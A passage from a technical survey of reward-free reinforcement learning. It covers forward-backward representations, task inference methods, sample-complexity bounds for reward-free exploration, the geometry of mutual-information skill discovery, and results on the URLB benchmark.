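$$f(s,a,z)^{\top} b(s') \approx \frac{M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')}{\rho(s')}.$$

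Here $M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$, and $\rho(s')$ is the share of $s'$ in the pretraining data.

For each update, the algorithm draws a random $z$, a stored transition and an unrelated stored state $s'$. The predicted number of visits to $s'$ from the current state should equal $\gamma$ times the predicted number from the next state, plus 1 if the current state is $s'$. The update reduces any violation of this rule. The policy $\pi_z$ takes the action with the largest $f(s,a,z)^{\top} z$, so it depends on the forward network, which in turn has to predict where that policy leads.

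Once someone reveals a reward, the agent averages the backward vectors of its stored states, weighting each by its reward:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)\, b(s)\big].$$

The same vector then selects the policy, because

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi_{z_r}}(s,a,s')\, r(s') = f(s,a,z_r)^{\top}\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,b(s')\,r(s') = f(s,a,z_r)^{\top} z_r.$$

The action with the largest product therefore has the highest return. If the approximation were exact for every $z$, the selected policy would be optimal for every reward.

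In the fork example, vectors of four numbers are enough if only the final state of each episode counts and the data contain the four end states equally often. Let $b(L)$ be (4, 0, 0, 0), $b(A)$ be (0, 4, 0, 0), and so on. The task vector is then the list of rewards in L, A, B and C. The forward vector for going left is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for going right has its 1 in the position of whichever of A, B and C has the highest reward. For rewards of 0.2, 0, 1 and 0, left is worth 0.2 and right is worth 1, so the agent goes right and then to B.

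Task vectors can also be combined. Touati and Ollivier sent an agent to a goal while keeping it away from forbidden places by subtracting the backward vectors of those places from that of the goal. Adding the vectors of two goals sent the agent to the nearer one. In the later tests by Touati and colleagues on 13 tasks from the robot benchmark, FB reached 85% of the score of ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the same good dataset with the rewards added.

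### Rewards the vector cannot express

Suppose the fork's vectors have only two numbers, and A, B and C share the backward vector (0, 4/3). The task vector then contains the reward in L and the average reward of A, B and C. A reward of 1 in A and −1 in B produces (0, 0), the same as no reward. If the reward is 0.5 in L and 1 in A, the task vector is (0.5, 1/3), so the agent goes left and gets 0.5, whereas an agent with four-number vectors would get 1.

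Touati and Ollivier expected small vectors to preserve broad patterns of reward and blur local detail. With 25-number vectors, their agent in a maze often stopped right next to its goal. One remedy is to decide in advance what rewards may depend on. For the video game Ms. Pac-Man, they trained the backward network only on the character's position, so vectors of about 100 numbers were enough for the agent to reach places on the screen. But the resulting task vector could not represent a reward that depended on anything else.

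In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that an exact FB representation needs at least as many numbers as there are pairs of states and actions. With fewer, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in predicted return. For a robot with continuous joint angles, an exact representation would need infinitely many.

They also found that training can fail to converge even in a tiny world that resembles the fork, with a start state and two absorbing states. After 100,000 updates, FB had not reached an exact solution, although the policies it selected were close to optimal. Their alternative, one-step FB, predicts only where the policy that collected the data would lead, which removes the circular dependence between policy and prediction. In the same world, its errors fell below one in a million within 40,000 updates.

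On four tasks with a four-legged robot, one-step FB scored 645 on average, compared with 246 for FB. On four tasks with a two-legged robot, it scored slightly lower than FB, 379 compared with 400. One-step FB is limited because it improves on the data-collecting policy only once. If that policy chooses at random among the doors at R, one-step FB estimates that going right is worth only 1/3 when there is a reward of 1 in A. If there is also a reward of 0.5 in L, it goes left, even when its four-number vectors describe the reward perfectly.

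Some goals, such as visiting all end states equally often, do not correspond to any fixed reward on states. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) point out that FB may learn only deterministic policies, in which case it has no policy that goes left in a quarter of its episodes. They add a bonus for random action during training, so that short task vectors select nearly random policies and long ones select nearly deterministic ones. The agent then searches for the vector whose policy best meets the goal.

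### States the data hardly covers

FB can learn only about states in its data, so it needs exploration methods, such as those in the coverage section, to collect good data. The data also affects the task vector, because the fit gives most weight to the most common states. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), using a ring-shaped world where most of the data came from near the inner edge. When they rewarded regions shaped like a square, two circles or a cross, the usual calculation produced a smooth blur instead of the shape.

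Their method, ZOL, starts from the usual task vector and looks for a better one nearby. The trained networks already contain an estimate of how much more often a policy would visit a stored state than the data does:

$$w_z(s) \approx (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,a_0}\big[f(s_0,a_0,z)\big]^{\top} b(s).$$

ZOL reweights the stored rewards by these ratios to estimate the return of $\pi_z$ without running it, then adjusts $z$ to raise the estimate. On 16 robot and maze tasks, the average score rose from 592.5 to 627.2. ZOL evaluates only states in the data, so it cannot help with a task that requires the agent to spend much of its time in other states.

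### Task inference beyond least squares

A fitted reward can be accurate on average and still rank states wrongly. Suppose a single feature is −1 in 98 ordinary stored states, each with a reward of 0.1, and 1 in two goal states, each with a reward of 1. The least-squares weight is (−9.8 + 2)/100 = −0.078. The reconstructed reward is then 0.078 in the ordinary states and −0.078 in the goal states, so the agent avoids the goal states.

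Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, propose a correction called BLS. It divides the stored states into a high-reward set $G$ and a low-reward set $N$, starts from the least-squares vector, and reduces

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \log\sum_{s\in G} e^{-\phi(s)^{\top} z} + \log\sum_{s\in N} e^{\phi(s)^{\top} z} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[(\phi(s)^{\top} z - \phi(s)^{\top} z_{\mathrm{LS}})^2\big].$$

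The first term raises the lowest reconstructed rewards in $G$, and the second lowers the highest ones in $N$. The third keeps the reconstruction close to the least-squares one, $z_{\mathrm{LS}}$. The adjustment takes about a second and does not change the networks.

Tu and colleagues tested BLS on nine maze and object-handling tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the goal. When the agent received positions and joint angles directly, BLS raised the success rate from 28.7% to 35.1%, averaged over five ways of learning features. Two methods that trained on each task for 20 episodes reached 27.7% and 20.8%. With FB features, BLS reached 44.8%, compared with 40.8% for least squares and 40.2% for ZOL. Gains were generally smaller with camera images. BLS also improved results on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks with more continuous rewards.

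Longer vectors do not remove the need for better inference. In one maze, Tu and colleagues varied the number of features while keeping the number of reward labels fixed:

| Features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with least squares (%) | 70.9 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 22.0 |
| Success with BLS (%) | 84.7 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

BLS cannot restore a distinction that the features lack. In the two-number fork with a reward of 0.5 in L and 1 in A, raising the reconstructed reward in A raises it equally in B and C. With a small enough $\lambda$, the agent would go right and choose a door blindly, earning 1/3 on average instead of 0.5.

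Scores from different papers are hard to compare. FB's success rate on the "cube single play" task was 2% in Zheng and colleagues' experiments and 31% in Asadulaev and colleagues'.

### Finding the reward by acting

All these calculations need rewards for a set of stored states, typically 50,000. These rewards are easy to compute when the reward is a formula. But Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, note that the pretraining data may no longer be available, and that judging success from a camera image can take substantial resources. For an unknown reward, Touati and Ollivier suggested running the exploration policy again and recording the rewards it receives. Rupf and colleagues instead use the pretrained policies to look for the reward.

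Their method, OpTI-BFM, keeps a running least-squares estimate $\hat z$ of the task vector, together with a region of other vectors that fit the rewards seen so far. At each step, the agent chooses the policy with the highest return under the most favourable vector in that region:

$$z_t = \arg\max_z\; \psi(s_t,z)^{\top}\hat z + \beta\sqrt{\psi(s_t,z)^{\top} V^{-1}\psi(s_t,z)}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^{\top}.$$

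The first term is the return the agent expects. The second is large for policies that lead to features the agent has rarely observed, and $\beta$ sets its weight. If each feature marks one region of the environment, $V$ counts visits, and the uncertainty about a region visited $n$ times shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, like the count-based novelty reward. But here the agent explores only to identify the task, and it stops when further information would not change its choice of policy.

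On 12 tasks with three simulated robots, OpTI-BFM took at most five episodes (5,000 steps) to match the policy chosen with 50,000 labels. It could also follow a target walking speed that changed during the run if it gradually gave less weight to old observations. Otherwise, it had difficulty moving away from its first estimate.

Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, propose a very similar rule. In a grid of 81 squares with nine features and noisy rewards, the agent could act optimally after about 100 to 150 steps. When the features marked nine regions, it visited the regions efficiently but skipped some far corners, because every square in a region activates the same feature. Skipping them saves time if the reward depends only on the region, but it also means the agent has no reason to look for a reward specific to one corner,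 which its task vector could not represent anyway.

Searching by acting also brings back the problem of irreversible choices. In a fork without resets, an optimistic agent that tries L first and finds it empty can never use that information, because it cannot return to the fork.

### A repertoire without a preference

A single trained network can produce many different behaviours. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) froze such a network and searched its 50-number task vectors for policies that were good at a task and different from one another. They sorted behaviours into a grid of 2,500 types, based on features such as how a walking robot's feet touch the ground, and kept the best policy of each type. Searching task vectors produced better collections than searching the weights of ordinary policy networks. On the hardest tasks,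 where rewards were rare, methods that searched weights found almost nothing.

None of this requires the network to favour states with many exits. In the fork, if the reward is 1 in L and 0.9 in each of A, B and C, an FB agent goes left into the dead end, because its value for going right depends on the best single outcome there, not on how many there are. With the same weights, it goes right when the highest reward is in A. If rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent goes right in three quarters of tasks, but only because three of the four end states are on that side.

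The network may not favor moves that keep more end states reachable, even when doing so would increase the expected reward. Suppose the agent learns which end state is rewarded only after its first move. Going right then succeeds with probability 3/4 and going left with probability 1/4. If the agent starts with the average reward, 1/4 in each end state, FB values both moves at 1/4, because its estimates treat the task vector as fixed for the rest of the episode.

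## What can be proved about preparing for every possible reward

An exact forward-backward representation would select an optimal policy for every reward, but training does not guarantee an exact one. Stronger results exist for environments with a modest number of states. Jin and colleagues proved how much reward-free exploration an agent needs before it can compute a good policy for any later reward. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved that skills trained to maximise mutual information are, taken together, the best starting point against the worst possible reward, but their theorem relies on a much less realistic model of how an agent learns.

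### One dataset for every reward

Jin and colleagues consider an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Each step gives an undiscounted reward between 0 and 1, so an episode's return lies between 0 and $H$. A policy is $\epsilon$-optimal if its expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

The guarantee covers all reward functions at once. With high probability, the agent collects a dataset from which it can compute an $\epsilon$-optimal policy for any reward, even one that an adversary designs after inspecting the data.

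An agent can't learn much about a state it almost never reaches. Jin and colleagues therefore call a state $s$ $\delta$-significant at step $h$ if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\max_\pi P_h^\pi(s) \ge \delta.$$

The agent can ignore all other states because they hardly affect the return of any policy. A mistake about one of them changes the return by at most $H$, and there are at most $S$ of them at each of the $H$ steps, so ignoring them all changes the expected return by at most $\delta S H^2$. Jin and colleagues set $\delta = \epsilon/(2SH^2)$, which limits this error to at most $\epsilon/2$.

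They illustrate the definition with five states. The agent starts in $s_0$, where it has two actions, and the other four states are absorbing. Neither action can lead to $s_4$. The second action gives the best chance of reaching $s_2$, which is one in a million. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $s_2$ and $s_4$ are insignificant, while $s_1$ and $s_3$ are significant. Even if someone later put all the reward in $s_2$, an agent that knew nothing about $s_2$ would lose at most a millionth of $H$.

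In this example, the agent has to enter the dead ends $s_1$ and $s_3$ many times to learn where its actions lead, and each time it stays there until the episode ends. The next reset returns it to $s_0$, where both actions are available again. The guarantee is therefore about what the agent knows, not which state it is in when exploration ends. An agent whose last exploratory episode ended in $s_1$ is fully prepared if it gets another reset before it has to earn reward.

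Researchers have long been uneasy about relying on resets. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) notes that Claude-Nicolas Fiechter's 1994 algorithm needed a "restart button", and that later work presented this as a limitation.

### Learning a way to each state

Jin and colleagues' algorithm first learns how to reach each state. For each state and step, it defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It then runs EULER, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, on this reward and keeps all the policies that EULER tried. In the fork example, a reward for being in A after two moves produces policies that mostly go right and then to A. The algorithm modifies each policy to act at random once it reaches its target, since a later reward could make any action there important.

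The agent then collects its data. Before each episode, it picks one of the stored policies at random and follows it. If $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the resulting probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$ and taking action $a$, then

$$\frac{P_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH$$

for every significant state, every action and every policy $\pi$. The agent picks a policy for any particular target with probability $1/(SH)$. Those policies reach the target at least half as often, on average, as the best policy would, and the agent then takes any particular action with probability $1/A$. The fork has six states, three possible moves and three steps, if we count the end state as a step, so the bound is 108. Any move that some policy can make with certainty therefore appears in at least one in 108 recorded episodes, on average.

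This mixture resembles the collection of policies that Hazan and colleagues use to maximise the entropy of state visits. Jin and colleagues show that an exact maximum-entropy policy would also collect suitable data. But Hazan and colleagues' method needs a number of episodes that grows as $S^5$ to approximate that policy closely enough.

### Why the data suffice

Once someone reveals a reward, the agent plans with a model built from its data. It estimates each transition probability by counting. If it took an action 200 times in some state and reached a particular next state 50 times, it estimates a probability of 1/4.

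The estimates are worse for states that are hard to reach, but errors there matter less. Suppose the best attempt to reach a state succeeds with probability $\lambda$. In $N$ episodes the agent gets a number of visits proportional to $N\lambda$, so the error of its estimates shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N\lambda}$. No policy is affected by that error more than a fraction $\lambda$ of the time, so the effect on its return is proportional to

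$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\lambda}} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{N}}.$$

If the agent can reach a state in only 1% of episodes, the errors in its estimates for that state are ten times as large as for a state it can always reach. Each error counts for a hundredth as much, so the effect on the return is a tenth as large.

Jin and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the model's predicted return is within $\epsilon$ of the true return for every policy and every reward. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the best policy has a true return of 5. Its predicted return is then at least 4.9. A planner accurate to 0.1 finds a policy with a predicted return of at least 4.8, and that policy's true return is at least 4.7. The total loss is at most $3\epsilon$, and the agent can reduce it by collecting more data.

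### The price of not knowing the reward

For small $\epsilon$, Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that every algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes in the worst environments. An agent that knows the reward while it explores needs only about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$, so preparing for every reward requires at least $S$ times as many episodes.

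Suppose there are 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and the agent may lose 0.2 points of return out of a possible 10. The formulas give 1 million episodes for a known reward, at least 100 million to prepare for every reward, and 100 billion for Jin and colleagues' algorithm. The formulas omit constants, so the ratios between these numbers are more informative than the numbers.

The factor $S$ appears because an agent that knows the reward only has to estimate a single number for each action. Suppose a lever sends the agent to one of 100 absorbing states, 50 with a probability of 1.1% each and 50 with a probability of 0.9% each. If the agent knows which 50 states give a reward, it only has to count how often it lands in any of them. A few hundred pulls are enough to distinguish a success rate of 55% from one of 50%. If any 50 states might later give a reward, the agent has to learn which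 states are more likely. Each state comes up about once in 100 pulls, so this takes roughly 100 times as many pulls.

The proof of the lower bound builds a large environment from such choices. A branching path leads to many places like the one with the lever, and the agent can reach any of them. A later reward might require it to act well at any of these places, so it has to learn them all. The end states are absorbing and can give a reward at every remaining step, so landing in a bad one can lose the agent up to $H$ in total reward. The agent therefore needs estimates $H$ times as accurate, which take $H^2$ times as much data.

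The full upper bound has a second term, of order $S^4AH^7/\epsilon$, for learning how to reach each state. In the example, this term comes to $2 \times 10^{16}$ episodes, compared with 100 billion for the first term. The first term is larger only when $\epsilon$ is below about one in a million. The theorem shows how the necessary exploration grows but does not give a realistic training budget.

### Tighter bounds

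Kaufmann and colleagues avoid training a separate set of policies for every target. Their algorithm, RF-UCRL, calculates how wrong the current model could be about any policy under any reward:

$$E_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{H-h,\; (H-h)\sqrt{\frac{2\beta}{n_h(s,a)}} + \sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\max_b E_{h+1}(s',b)\Big\}.$$

Here $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, $\hat P$ is the estimated model, and $\beta$ sets the level of confidence. The square root measures uncertainty about the current action, and the sum adds uncertainty about what follows. The agent takes the action with the largest $E$ and stops exploring when the largest $E$ at the start of the episode falls to $\epsilon/2$. The square root is a count-based novelty reward like those in the coverage section, but RF-UCRL also has a proof and a stopping rule. It needs on the order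 of $H^4S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

Pierre Ménard and colleagues reduced this to $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ with a bonus that falls as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ridel and Cohen (2026) then proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that this rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors if the effects of actions may change from step to step. They modified the branching environment by letting the agent wait at the start and giving each departure time its own transition probabilities. A later reward can require leaving at any step, so the agent has to learn roughly $H$ times as much.

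The table shows only the leading terms, with the example of 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\epsilon = 0.2$.

| Result | Order of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known reward, fixed dynamics | $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ | 1 million |
| Known reward, dynamics that vary by step | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 10 million |
| Every reward: Jin and colleagues' lower bound, fixed dynamics | $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ | 100 million |
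| Every reward: Ridel and Cohen's lower bound, varying dynamics | $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 1 billion |
| Every reward: Ménard and colleagues' algorithm | $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 1 billion |
| Every reward: Kaufmann and colleagues' algorithm | $S^2AH^4/\epsilon^2$ | 10 billion |
| Every reward: Jin and colleagues' algorithm | $S^2AH^5/\epsilon^2$ | 100 billion |

Long episodes don't necessarily make preparation much harder. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) assume fixed dynamics and limit the total reward of an episode to 1. Their algorithm needs about $S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, with only a logarithmic dependence on $H$. Part of the improvement comes from ignoring absorbing states that the agent rarely enters. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, and the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of falling into a trap at each step. It spends an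 average of about half a step per episode in the trap, which makes the trap look important. But it falls in during only about one episode in a thousand, so ignoring the trap reduces the expected total reward by at most 0.001.

### When only some rewards are possible

Preparing for any reward an adversary might choose after seeing the data is a demanding requirement. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) instead considers an agent that later has to perform $N$ tasks. Its algorithm, UCBZero, explores without seeing any reward and needs on the order of $\log(N)\,H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes, so a factor of $\log N$ replaces the extra factor of $S$.

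The logarithm appears because the chance that the data are misleading about a given reward falls exponentially as the agent collects more data. Going from a thousand candidate rewards to a million only doubles $\log N$. Jin and colleagues' lower bound uses a number of rewards that grows exponentially with $S$, so $\log N$ is about as large as $S$.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the requirement to about $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ if the number of rewards is at most polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$. The candidate rewards must not depend on the collected data, but the agent doesn't need to know them while it explores. This rate is the best possible even for an agent that knows its one reward from the start, so exploring without seeing the rewards takes almost no extra data in the worst case. The extra factor of $S$ therefore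 comes from preparing for an enormous number of rewards at once.

That saving is guaranteed only at high accuracy, because these bounds also have second terms. In the example, the leading term of Li and colleagues' bound exceeds the second only when $\epsilon$ is below about $2 \times 10^{-11}$. Ridel and Cohen raise this threshold to about 0.001. They replace the many separate training runs with a single run in which the reward for each state-action pair falls as the agent visits it more. They collect data with the average of all the policies from that run.

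The guarantee for an unlimited number of rewards requires the agent to know each reward function. Zhang and colleagues prove that the factor $\log N$ is unavoidable if the agent sees only noisy samples of each reward at the places it visited. With enough different rewards, some of the samples will be misleading by chance, so no fixed amount of exploration is enough for all of them.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

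An agent that keeps its data can plan again for each reward, but one that keeps only a set of skills has to rely on the policies it already has. To study how well this works, Eysenbach and colleagues describe each policy by its state occupancy. With three states, an occupancy is three numbers that add up to 1, which we can draw as a point in a triangle.

The achievable occupancies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. It has no dents because the agent can mix any two policies by flipping a weighted coin before each episode to decide which one to follow. In the fork, if we count only the end states, the polytope is a triangular pyramid with corners at L, A, B and C, and the policy that visits all four equally often is at its centre.

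A reward function is a direction in the same space. The expected reward is $\sum_s \rho(s)\,r(s)$, where $\rho$ is the policy's occupancy, so the best policy is the one whose occupancy is farthest in the direction $r$. Because the achievable occupancies form a shape with flat sides, at least one of the farthest points is a corner. Each corner is also the best point for some reward. An agent that knew a policy for every corner would have an optimal policy for every reward that depends only on the state, but Eysenbach and colleagues know of no practical algorithm that finds all the corners.

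### Why skills miss some corners

The mutual information between skills and states is the average divergence of the skills from their mean:

$$I(s;z) = \sum_z p(z)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(s \mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s)\big).$$

Here $\rho(s \mid z)$ is the occupancy of skill $z$ and $\rho(s)$ is the average occupancy over all skills. A skill inside the polytope is a mixture of corners, and replacing it with those corners raises the mutual information. Skills that maximise mutual information therefore lie at corners, so each one is optimal for some reward.

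But the objective leaves out corners that are too close to the average. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that every skill in use has the same divergence from the average, and that any policy with a smaller divergence gets a probability of zero. For example, suppose an agent makes one choice that leads to one of three end states, X, Y or Z:

| Policy | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
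| Second | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

All three policies are corners, and the third is the best one if only Z gives a reward. But the mutual information objective is highest when the agent uses only the first two, each half the time. Their average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), and each diverges from it by 0.45 bits, compared with only 0.22 bits for the third policy. Using the third policy in a tenth of episodes would lower the mutual information from 0.45 to 0.42 bits. If someone later puts a reward of 1 in Z, the agent's best skill earns 0.1 on average, while the third policy would earn 0.3.

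Adding more skill codes does not help. An agent with ten codes would use them all for copies of the first two policies, because using one for the third would lower the score. In general, there are at most $S$ different skills unless several corners happen to be equally far from the average. The average occupancy has $S-1$ free numbers, and the common divergence brings the total to $S$ unknowns. Each skill adds one equation, so $S$ skills determine them all, and another skill could satisfy its equation only by coincidence.

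There can be as many as $A^S$ corners. With 10 states and 4 actions, there could be more than a million corners but usually no more than 10 different skills, so even the best skill can do poorly on many rewards.

Eysenbach and colleagues also examine two possible remedies. Including the agent's actions in the mutual information allows more skills, but in one of their examples these still cover only three of six corners. Training a policy to repeat each state-action pair also fails. If two states are equally rewarding, the agent may do best to stay in whichever one it starts in, but a policy trained to reach one will leave the other. Jin and colleagues also train policies for individual targets, but only to collect data, so their agent can plan to stay put even though none of its exploration policies does so.

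### The best starting point against an adversary

The missed corners do not rule out a different use for the skills. Suppose the agent chooses a starting occupancy $\rho$, an adversary then chooses a reward $r$, and the agent moves to a new occupancy $\rho^*$. Eysenbach and colleagues define its cost as

$$C(\rho, r) = \min_{\rho^*}\Big\{\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\Big\},$$

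where $\rho^+$ is the occupancy of the best policy for $r$. The first two terms are the regret, or the reward the agent still misses after adapting. The last is the cost of changing its behaviour. Their theorem is

$$\min_\rho \max_r\, C(\rho, r) = \max_{p(z)} I(s;z),$$

and the best starting point is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information. To start there, the agent draws one of these skills at random for each episode.

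The agent can always move straight to the best policy. Its regret is then zero, and it pays only the divergence of that policy from the starting point. So its cost never exceeds the divergence of the most distant achievable policy. The adversary can force the agent to pay that much by choosing

$$r(s) = \log\frac{\rho^+(s)}{\rho(s)},$$

where $\rho^+$ is now the most distant policy. With this reward, stopping anywhere short of $\rho^+$ costs at least as much as going all the way. The best start is therefore the point that minimises the largest divergence, like the best site for a fire station that has to serve even the most remote house. A classic result in information theory identifies this point with the average that maximises mutual information.

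For the three policies above, the divergences in bits are:

| Starting point | To first | To second | To third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two learned skills | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Average of all three policies | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| First policy alone | 0 | 2.10 | 0.69 | 2.10 |

Adding the missing policy to the average would make the worst case slightly worse, so the skills give the best starting point even though they can't solve every task themselves.

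### How much the theorem assumes

The adaptation formula leaves out most of the difficulty of reinforcement learning. Suppose the agent starts from the average of the two skills and the reward is 100 in Z. Keeping its old behaviour would have a regret of 20, but the formula assigns a penalty of 0.22 to switching to the third policy. It adds no penalty for discovering that the reward is in Z or for finding a policy that goes there more often. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their adaptation step ignores how the agent collects data, estimates occupancies and updates its policy's parameters. They describe it as a hypothetical and very strong learning algorithm that searches directly among occupancies. In practice, computing such a step would probably require more exploration, which pretraining was supposed to reduce.

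The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is to change behaviour. It measures how much the agent's state visits change, but not how hard the new movements are to learn, and it is infinite if the new policy visits a state that the starting policy never visits. But multiplying the divergence by a constant would not change the best starting point, because the adversary could scale the reward to match.

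In the fork, an agent that visits all four end states equally often has a divergence of 2 bits to each corner. One that always goes right and then picks a door at random has only 1.58 bits to A, B and C, but an infinite divergence to L. By the theorem's criterion, the agent should therefore end a quarter of episodes in the dead end, just as skill discovery does with four codes. The theorem also assumes that the agent can adapt from the start of an episode, because an agent already stuck in L could not move to A.

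An adversarial reward is the right test if nothing is known about future tasks, but it can be too pessimistic otherwise. Suppose the four tasks in the fork have known frequencies and rewards large enough that the agent always adapts completely. To minimise the average cost, the agent should, before adapting, visit each end state as often as that state's task occurs. If L is the rewarded state in one task out of a thousand, the agent should go there in one episode out of a thousand. Eysenbach and colleagues draw a similar contrast with meta-learning, in which an agent practises on a known distribution of tasks and researchers usually measure its average performance. Their theorem assumes the agent has no such information, so it does not predict what an agent would learn from multitask reward.

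The theorem also does not justify the usual way of using skills, which is to pick the best one and fine-tune its weights. The theorem starts from an average of occupancies, whereas fine-tuning starts from a single policy and searches among network weights. Eysenbach and colleagues also treat each skill as if it had its own parameters, but in practice the skills share one network, which may not be able to represent every achievable occupancy.

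### Finding the missing corners

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) extend this geometric analysis in *Task Adaptation from Skills*. They argue that successful adaptation depends on skills being both diverse and easy to separate. They also propose training objectives that replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which METRA also uses. One of these objectives can discover more of the policies that might be optimal for a later task than mutual information can. They show that another algorithm, PWSEP, can in theory discover all of them. This overcomes the limit of $S$ different skills, but a complete set can still be very large. In an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and the maximum number of corners, the agent would have to learn and store more than a million policies.

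## How much pretraining speeds up learning in benchmarks

The theorems cover environments small enough to list state by state. For robots and video games, researchers have to measure whether pretraining helps, and the results have improved a lot since 2021. Early methods often did little better than no pretraining. Later agents that learned a model of their environment came close to full performance with a twentieth of the usual practice on each task.

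### The 2021 benchmark

Before Laskin and colleagues released URLB, researchers tested each intrinsic reward with different learning algorithms and on different tasks, so it was hard to tell which reward worked best. URLB runs eight methods with the same learning algorithm and changes only the intrinsic reward. The curiosity methods are ICM, RND and disagreement, the entropy methods are APT and ProtoRL, and the skill methods are DIAYN, SMM and APS, which also uses APT's reward.

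Each of the three robots has four tasks. The two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run and flip, and the arm has to reach one of four positions. Each method's score is an average over ten random seeds, after up to 2 million steps without reward and 100,000 with it. A score of 100% is what the same learning algorithm achieves after 2 million steps of training on the task's reward alone.

No method came close to 100% on most tasks, and the best reached 40 to 70%. When the agent received joint positions and velocities directly, starting from random weights worked about as well as most kinds of pretraining. Random weights did worse when the agent received camera images, so pretraining had more room to help. Pretrained agents also did worse with images, and most methods lost 20 to 50% of their score.

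Laskin and colleagues found that scores stayed flat or fell with longer pretraining in nine of 18 experiments. Each experiment covered one combination of method family, robot and type of observation. The narrow final policies described in the coverage section may be part of the reason, because only the final weights carry over.

Skill methods came last overall, and none had the best average score on any task. APT and ProtoRL did best when agents received joint readings as input, and ICM did best when they received images. But every method used the same fine-tuning procedure, and Laskin and colleagues suspected that skill methods in particular needed a better one.

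### Adding a world model

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) raised the score for learning from camera images to 93.59%. Its agent extends DreamerV2, which learns a world model, a set of networks that compress each image into a short code and predict the next code from the current one and the action. The agent can then train its policy on sequences predicted by the model instead of real steps. The world model is still useful when the task begins because the robot moves the same way as before, whereas in an agent without one, everything that pretraining produces is tuned to an intrinsic reward that is no longer there.

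| Agent | Reward-free pretraining | World model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | no | no | 17.7% |
| DreamerV2 | no | yes | 28.2% |
| Disagreement | yes | no | 39.0% |
| Plan2Explore | yes | yes | 76.6% |
| Plan2Explore with selective fine-tuning | yes | yes | 83.1% |
| The same with a planner | yes | yes | 88.9% |
| The same with a different intrinsic reward | yes | yes | 93.6% |

The first four rows are close to a controlled experiment, because Plan2Explore uses the disagreement reward inside a Dreamer agent. Pretraining adds 21 points without a world model and 48 points with one. The world model adds only 11 points without pretraining, since 100,000 steps provide little data to train it.

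Selective fine-tuning adds about 6 points. The agent always keeps the world model and discards its critic, the network that estimates future reward, because the critic has learned to predict intrinsic rewards. It keeps the pretrained policy for the two walking robots but discards it for the arm, where the policy slowed learning. The arm gets a reward only near its target, and the exploratory policy tended to move it far from its starting position, usually farther from the target than random movements would. The disadvantage grew when Rajeswar and colleagues shrank the rewarded area.

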